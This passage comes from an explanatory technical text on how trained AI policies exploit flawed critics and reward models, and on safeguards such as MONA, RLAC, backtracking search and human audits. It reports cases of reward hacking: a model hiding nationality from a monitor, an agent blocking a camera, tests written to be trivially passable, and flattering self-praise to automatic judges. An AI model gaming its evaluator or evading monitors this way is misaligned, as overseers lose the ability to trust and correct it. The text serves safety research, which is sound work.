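Uncertainty-aware search sometimes keeps candidates that the value model is unsure about. It recovered most of the performance that guided search loses with many solutions, but with 16 solutions it only matched plain sampling. The method suits a search that ends with an answer checker, where the main danger is discarding the right path. It would be risky for choosing a robot's movements, because an uncertain candidate may also be dangerous.

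Yu and colleagues report that the method was ineffective on MATH, a harder set of problems where the value model performs poorly. The spread also can't be used to detect when the value model is confidently wrong.

### A search that can go back

Maximin search keeps varied candidates in case the critic is wrong about some of them. The backtracking search of Rohatgi and colleagues can also undo its steps. At each point it does one of the following:

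1. With probability one half, it stays where it is. The proof needs this pause.
2. Otherwise, it either adds a token or erases the last one. The weight on adding a token is the model's probability for that token times the critic's value for the longer text. The weight on erasing is the critic's value for the current text.

If the critic overrates a partial answer by 10%, a search that can backtrack is more likely to enter that answer but also more likely to back out of it, and the two effects cancel over many steps. Errors accumulate in a search that only moves forward because it can't back out of overrated answers.

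Backtracking also helps when the critic reacts late. In one example, the critic's value for a text ignores its last token. A forward search then gets no guidance and generates text exactly as the unguided model would. A backtracking search can detect a bad token one step later and erase it.

As described earlier, the search can match a perfect critic's results if every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth and a checker scores finished answers exactly. The bound on the number of steps grows with the fourth power of that factor, so the search may need 16 times as many steps with a critic that can be wrong by a factor of two as with a perfect one. Many runs also end on an unfinished answer and have to start again.

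Learned critics rarely satisfy such a strict condition. If the errors are small only on average over the good answers, the search is still guaranteed to find most kinds of good answer reasonably often. Teams usually train and test a critic on the unguided model's ordinary text, but a small average error on that text isn't enough for any efficient method.

The experiments were small. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92.2 to 69.8. The distribution of object types and the variety of cases stayed about the same. Backtracking generally took more computation. It also relies on the final checker, so it can't correct a reward model that gives bad answers higher scores than good ones. And it only works when steps can be undone, which excludes physical actions such as a robot dropping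 a glass.

### Screening new experience

Some exploitation begins when an agent stumbles on an unexpectedly large reward and learns to repeat whatever produced it. Opryshko and colleagues check such experiences before the agent learns from them. When an observed reward differs enough from what the agent's reward model predicted, their method does the following:

1. Copy the agent twice and train both copies briefly, one with the new experience and one without it.
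2. Run both resulting policies in a simulator, and score them with the agent's current reward model and critic, which stay fixed during the comparison.
3. Keep the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score.

In one grid game, the agent's task is to push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives a large bonus. Repeatedly collecting the bonus moves the box down. The copy of the agent that trains on the bonus starts pushing the box down. The current critic gives this behaviour a low score, so the agent discards the experience.

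If the scores are always within ε of the true returns, the method never accepts an experience that makes the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε. This bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could still add up.

The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven test tasks (four grid games and three simulated robots), while ordinary training exploited the faulty rewards. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. A simpler version, which learned a reward model from the initial clean data and then froze it, did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection may therefore come from the clean data. Without any clean data, the full method did no better than ordinary training in the box game.

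Comparing the policy before and after a single update didn't work reliably. By the time one update changes the behaviour, the critic already gives the exploit a high value. The method also fails if the evaluator scores the exploit highly from the beginning. Robometer gave wrong-drawer episodes nearly the same scores as successes, so a comparison based on those scores would probably not have flagged them.

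### Retraining the evaluator as the policy changes

A fixed evaluator has fixed mistakes, which the policy can learn to exploit. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model together with an adversary that looks for the model's mistakes. They call the adversary a critic, although it doesn't predict returns. It reads an answer and names one likely error, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that would crash a program. An external validator then checks whether the error is real. If it is, the adversary earns a reward, and if not, the language model does.

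For eight-sentence biographies, this raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and took 5.7 times as many checks. FactScore was both the validator and the source of the final score, so the biographies don't provide an independent test.

In the code experiment, the researchers graded the programs on separate benchmarks. With a frozen adversary, the share of its proposed tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. With a retrained adversary, the share stayed above 39%. On one benchmark, the model writing the programs passed 93.3% of problems with the retrained adversary, 92.1% with the frozen one and 91.5% before training.

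Training against a frozen adversary can give a higher accuracy score while reducing the number of correct facts the writer produces. In a biography experiment with a smaller model, 82.5% of facts were correct with a frozen adversary and 81.7% with a retrained one, but the writer trained against the frozen adversary produced only 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6. Retraining the adversary helps only if the validator's verdicts are reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

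Where no automatic validator exists, people have to label the current policy's behaviour. The number of labels they need depends heavily on when they check. In the earlier shirt example, the robot flings the shirt in 1% of attempts before training and 3.9% after one round. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fling in a random sample, people would have to watch about 300 attempts before training, but only about 75 after the first round. They would see the flings sooner if they started with the attempts that the critic scored highest. They also need the random sample, because it shows how common the problem is and includes failures that the critic rates as average.

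New labels correct only the mistakes that labellers can see. An exploit that fools both the labellers and the critic will get good labels, and retraining will reinforce it.

### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant for exploits that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the observation that many such exploits need at least two steps, where an early step pays off only because of a later one. An ordinary agent learns to maximise its return, which includes all later rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximise

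r(s,a) + approval(s,a),

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. Each step's training ignores what happens afterwards. If the overseer sees no good reason for the early step, the agent gets no reward for taking it, even if it would have led to a large reward later.

The approval acts as a critic, but it must not learn from the outcomes of the agent's actions. An ordinary critic trained on a successful exploit assigns a higher value to the steps before it. Retraining a critic on fresh outcomes helps against ordinary errors, but here it would bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that multi-step exploits can return when the approval depends on outcomes.

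They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on a separate set of thorough tests.
- A language model rewrites a loan application and then decides on it. The reward favours decisions that depend on nationality, while a monitor looks for mentions of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its rewritten text, and MONA did not.
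- In a small grid game, an agent can block a camera and then score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original team's released data that ordinary training ended with this exploit 91.5% of the time. MONA ended with none, and with the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

The overseer in that last result had exact knowledge of the game. Heath replaced it with a learned classifier and still saw no exploitation, but the best version did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiment used about a million, and this may explain much of the drop. It may also explain the lack of exploitation, since an agent that has barely learned anything has little chance to learn an exploit.

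MONA's lasting drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who shared the experts' first impression would have trained the agent not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues think this drawback outweighs MONA's benefits for the systems of 2025, and recommend MONA only as preparation for much stronger systems.

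MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits, such as a chatbot flattering its user or an agent making a bad action look good to the overseer.

### A worked audit

No safeguard above covers every kind of error, so a team also needs a way to detect exploitation during training. Suppose a robot learns to fold shirts, a visual reward model scores each finished shirt as a pass or fail, and a critic trained on those scores supplies the advantages. The numbers in this example are invented.

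Before training starts, the team sets up the following procedure for every round:

1. Run the new policy 400 times from ordinary starting positions. Record the critic's predicted chance of success for the first grip the robot chooses, and don't retrain the critic until the comparison is complete.
2. Have people inspect the finished shirts without seeing any scores. Their verdicts never enter training.
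3. Mix the 50 training examples with the highest advantages into a larger random set, and have someone watch them all without knowing which are which.
4. Stop if the average prediction exceeds the success rate that people found by more than 7 percentage points, or if more than 5 of the 50 examples show bad behaviour. Go back to the last policy that passed.

If the true success rate is 70%, the rate measured over 400 attempts has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. A limit of 7 points is about three times that, so a well-calibrated critic would rarely cause a false alarm.

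| Round | Critic's prediction | Passes from the reward model | Passes from people | Prediction minus people | Bad examples among the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 59% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 66% | 65% | 65% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 72% | 70% | 69% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 70% | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 85% | 84% | 66% | 19 | 24 |

Both alarms go off in round 3, so the team goes back to the policy from round 2. A rule that waited for the success rate to fall would have missed the problem in round 3, when the rate was still rising. Without the rollback, the rate would have fallen from 70% to 66% in round 4. Even that drop could be luck, while the gap of 19 points is about eight standard errors.

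The third column helps the team find the cause. The critic's predictions stay within two points of the reward model's passes, so the critic is predicting its training signal well. The reward model is passing bad folds, so retraining the critic on more of the reward model's scores wouldn't help. If the second and third columns had diverged, the critic would be at fault. A team that compared predictions only with the training reward would have seen nothing wrong in this example.

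Opryshko and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a frozen reward model and no screening. In one run, the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. A prediction above the highest possible return should be enough to stop training without waiting for human checks.

Language-model teams can monitor for exploitation automatically between human checks, using little compute. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that answers that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from the original model's answers in the reward model's internal representation. They flag an answer if less than 1% of ordinary answers would lie that far away, and propose stopping training when the share of flagged answers rises. They used GPT-4 to decide which answers were exploiting the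 reward model, so their test could have missed exploits that GPT-4 didn't recognise. The method could also flag an unusually good answer.

The audit can easily miss rare disasters. If 400 attempts contain no dangerous movement, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. For failures this rare, tests that deliberately provoke them are a better use of time than more ordinary attempts.

The independent measure can also become less reliable with repeated use. If the team tries twenty training settings and keeps the one people rate best, it has optimised against the human ratings, and the chosen setting's score will be too high for the same reason that the action the critic scores highest is overrated. The team should therefore hold back a final batch of checks and use it only once, after making every other choice.

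## Whether a policy can be made safe by an evaluator nobody can fully check

The audit of the shirt-folding robot works because people can recognise a bad fold. A research plan or a long mathematical argument is harder to judge, so an evaluator's mistakes about such work may go unnoticed for years. Alignment researchers disagree about whether training with such an evaluator can still produce a safe policy. Much of the disagreement is about what the trained policy ends up aiming at.

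### Aiming at a high rating

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made the pessimistic case in a series of essays in 2022. Suppose an AI system consists of an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. The designers want diamonds, so the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce, and the actor aims to find the plan with the highest score. A plan could achieve that score by producing many diamonds or by causing the grader to overestimate how many it will produce.

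An actor that can take any of ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible plans. The grader must not overrate any of them so much that it scores above the best honest plan, and a more capable actor is better at finding plans that do. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

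One objection is that checking a plan is usually easier than inventing it. Turner replies that this stops being true once the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to get past it.

Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about whether his mother would rate him as hard-working. They behave alike at first. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother rates him higher when he spends time near a gym teacher she has a crush on, so he spends more time there and works less. The first child has no reason to look for such tricks, however clever he becomes.

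Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds directly. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, a later essay, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Designers could reward a pretrained model whenever it collects a diamond, until it tends to choose actions that lead to diamonds. The rewards would shape the agent without becoming its goal. Such an agent would consider only a handful of the 10²⁰ plans, and it would avoid fooling itself because self-deception leads to fewer diamonds. Its values wouldn't have to be perfect either. A person who likes sweets has many small habits that lead to eating them, and would still like sweets after losing one of those habits.

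### Replies to the argument

In the online discussions that followed, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that searching a huge space of plans for the highest score is dangerous, but asked how designers would instil the right value instead. Trainers might reward the agent for producing pictures of diamonds that they mistook for real ones. Or they might reward it for making real diamonds when it only wanted pretty, transparent rocks. That agent might later fill the universe with quartz without trying to fool anyone, and the outcome would be just as bad. Shah also argued that a grader doesn't need to be perfect, only robust enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors.

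Steven Byrnes thought the two designs had the same problem. In both, the agent exploits the gap between the designer's idea of a diamond and the standard it pursues, whether that standard is the grader's scores or the agent's own idea of a diamond. An agent with its own values would regard what the designer calls an exploit as a clever new way to make diamonds. Byrnes also suspected that Turner's real target was simple graders that nobody updates. Turner later put much of this disagreement down to unclear writing, and specified that the argument concerns agents whose main or only aim is the grader's output.

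Wei Dai pointed out that people have their own values and still invent cults and fall for crazy ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society would have many more chances to come across a persuasive bad idea. Another commenter, tailcalled, imagined the hard-working child reading popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder. Turner accepted that such mistakes can happen, and said Dai's point about religions made dangerous ideas seem more common. But Turner maintained that an agent with its own values has a reason to avoid these mistakes, while an agent that aims at ratings has a reason to look for them.

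That difference is real, but it doesn't make the alternative safe. Greater intelligence might help an agent avoid deceiving itself, but it won't correct a value that training got wrong. The alternative does make the evaluator's job easier, because the evaluator only has to judge behaviour that occurs in training, not every plan the agent might ever think of. Evaluators can still fail at this, as the reward model did in the drawer experiment in *CriticHack*, where it only had to tell which of two drawers a robot had opened.

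### What carries over to each use of a critic

Turner explicitly excluded training from the argument. Rewarding a policy makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, but it doesn't necessarily give the policy the goal of getting reward. So how much of the argument applies to a trained policy depends on how the system uses its critic.

Weighting, filtering and labelling use the critic only during training. The statistical part of the argument still applies, because actions that the critic overrates become more common whether or not the policy has any information about the critic. The claim about motives doesn't apply, because the robot could learn to open the wrong drawer without representing the reward model. Without further training, such a policy has no process for finding new exploits in the critic, but correcting the critic won't change the policy's behaviour either.

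If the critic also chooses among actions while the policy is running, the combined system searches for high scores, even if neither part has that goal. The danger depends on how wide the search is. Picking the highest-scoring of four actions from an imitation policy is like a person choosing among a few plans for the afternoon, which Turner doesn't count as aiming at ratings. Shah replied that considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself, because safety depends on where the plans came from. A long search, or one that follows the critic's gradient, is much closer to Turner's actor, which does aim at ratings. One advantage of using the critic while the policy is running is that corrections to it take effect immediately.

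The whole argument applies to a policy that has learned to predict its evaluator's verdicts and chooses answers that it predicts will be judged well. Such a policy could devise exploits that never occurred in training, and would get better at this as it became more capable. The language models that learned to impress automatic judges with fake policies and self-praise are not clear examples, because trial and error could have produced the same answers.

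One possible test is to convince the model that the evaluator's criteria have changed while the users' needs have not. The model should then change its answers if it aims for approval, but not if it aims to help users. A model that predicts its evaluators well might recognise the test, so passing it would be weak evidence that the model aims to help users.

Advantage conditioning may be more likely than weighting to produce a policy that models its critic, because every training example includes a label from the critic. A robot policy probably just learns to associate the label with certain movements. A large language model might learn a more general idea of what the critic scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake, and apply it to new situations. The experiments on advantage labels didn't test for this.

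Turner's objection also applies to agents that seek approval for one action at a time, if an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English. It would therefore apply to some uses of MONA, which doesn't prevent single-step exploits.

### How able and how motivated a system is to exploit its evaluator

The research nonprofit FAR.AI made a similar distinction in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The paper describes alignment proposals as a main system plus a helper, a second model that trains or checks the main one. It then gives subjective ratings of how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit the helper.

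| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate AI | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, amplified by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
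| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system's ability to fool the helper depends on how much computation it can use and how much information it has about the helper. It might have only rough information about the tests, or it might be able to query the helper or read its weights. The incentive to fool the helper is greatest when the helper's score is the training objective. Auditing tools don't supply a training signal, but they still create some incentive if developers use the results to decide when to stop a run or which settings to change.

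FAR.AI assumes that helpers will be exploitable, partly because of its own work on Go. Its researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, 97% of the time, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack still worked when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. Go is a hard case for an attacker because the program's purpose is to beat opponents. In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that this kind of vulnerability would be solved before AI transforms society.

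Imitation learning gets a lower rating because its objective is only to match the demonstrations. The closest thing to exploitation is overfitting, which FAR.AI considers fairly harmless. Some risk remains because training might give the policy goals of its own. The drawback is that imitation reaches only roughly human performance.

FAR.AI doesn't give advantage-weighted imitation a rating. If the method makes a single pass over recordings of people, the policy's incentive to exploit the critic should be close to that of plain imitation, because the weights are fixed before the policy trains and it can't increase them by behaving differently. But a low incentive only protects against a search for new errors, and the recordings may already contain actions that the critic overrates.

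Repeating the process moves it towards the top row of the table. Suppose the robot collects new data after each round and the same critic weights them again. After *k* rounds, the ideal policy is

π_k(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp( k·Q(s,a)/β ),

which is the same as one round at a temperature of β/k. (V(s) drops out because it is the same for every action in a state.) In the earlier example where the critic rates one bad action at +3, a single round at β = 4 gives a true gain of 0.07. Four rounds give a loss of 0.20, and eight give a loss of 0.64. A team could choose a cautious temperature and still end up optimising hard against the critic, simply by repeating a step that looked safe the first time.

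Retraining the critic on reliable outcomes between rounds can prevent this, as it can for π*0.6, but only if someone can tell whether the outcomes were good.

### Delayed outcomes and work beyond the evaluator's skill

Sometimes a reliable verdict comes too late to train on. The value of a research project may take years to become clear, so developers would have to use an earlier signal. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* measures how much a paper helped its field by how quickly it gathers citations. A critic could predict that speed accurately and still favour fashionable topics over important ones.

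Even citations take time. If the outcome takes two years and a team retrains its policy every month, the policy goes through 24 rounds of training before the first correction arrives. In the earlier best-of-4 example, four rounds were enough to raise shirt-flinging from 1% to 92%.

In other cases the evaluator isn't skilled enough to judge the work at all. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is particularly concerned about AI systems that do AI research, and wants benchmarks that measure how well reward models work on tasks people struggle to evaluate.

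*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a test of this kind for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote sets of research proposals, and four experienced safety researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters were strongly confident. The models being tested have to identify which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

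Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer 77% of the time, up from 53% before the discussions and filtering. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points because there were only 92 pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, though both were among the strongest models on other tasks. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

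On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, where guessing would get 9, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.03). Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happens because models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question when both answer the same one. In a critic, this bias is worse than random error, because a policy trained on its judgements would learn to write proposals that stick closely to the question, whether or not the research was worth doing.

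The 60% score may understate what models can do. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can recognise good research, because the benchmark measures agreement with experts and a model could reach 100% by sharing all their mistakes.

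Instructions can also change a judge's verdicts drastically. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised all the research proposals that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the unsound ones, so as a filter it would have let nearly everything through. With harsher instructions, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones.

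AI systems do much better at safety research when they can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents optimised scores on public benchmarks, which are proxies too. The more important result is therefore that the improvements carried over to a benchmark they had not optimised. No similar check exists for a proposal about the risks of systems that nobody has built yet.

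### Critics trained on the policy's own approved work

Retraining the critic on the policy's latest work helps much less when the labels come from a reviewer who misses certain errors.

Suppose a language model writes proofs, of which 85% are correct, 10% contain an obvious error and 5% contain a subtle one. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and approves every correct proof. The developers train the model to imitate the approved proofs, and then do the same again:

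| Rounds completed | Proofs with errors | Proofs that the reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 0.8% |

The proofs improve, but the rejection rate becomes a worse guide to how many are wrong. The reviewer rejects two thirds of the faulty proofs at the start, but fewer than a quarter after two rounds. A critic trained on the reviewer's verdicts would learn to predict that proofs with subtle errors usually pass review.

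The proofs can also get worse. Suppose correct proofs tend to be harder to follow, so the reviewer approves 70% of them but 80% of those with subtle errors. Proofs with subtle errors then become more common relative to correct ones in every round. After ten rounds they make up about 18% of all proofs, up from 5%, and there are almost no obvious errors left that could alert someone to the problem.

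The developers could plant errors in some of the proofs to estimate what share of errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of the planted subtle errors, there are probably about five times as many real subtle errors as it catches. The estimate covers only the kinds of error that the developers know how to plant.
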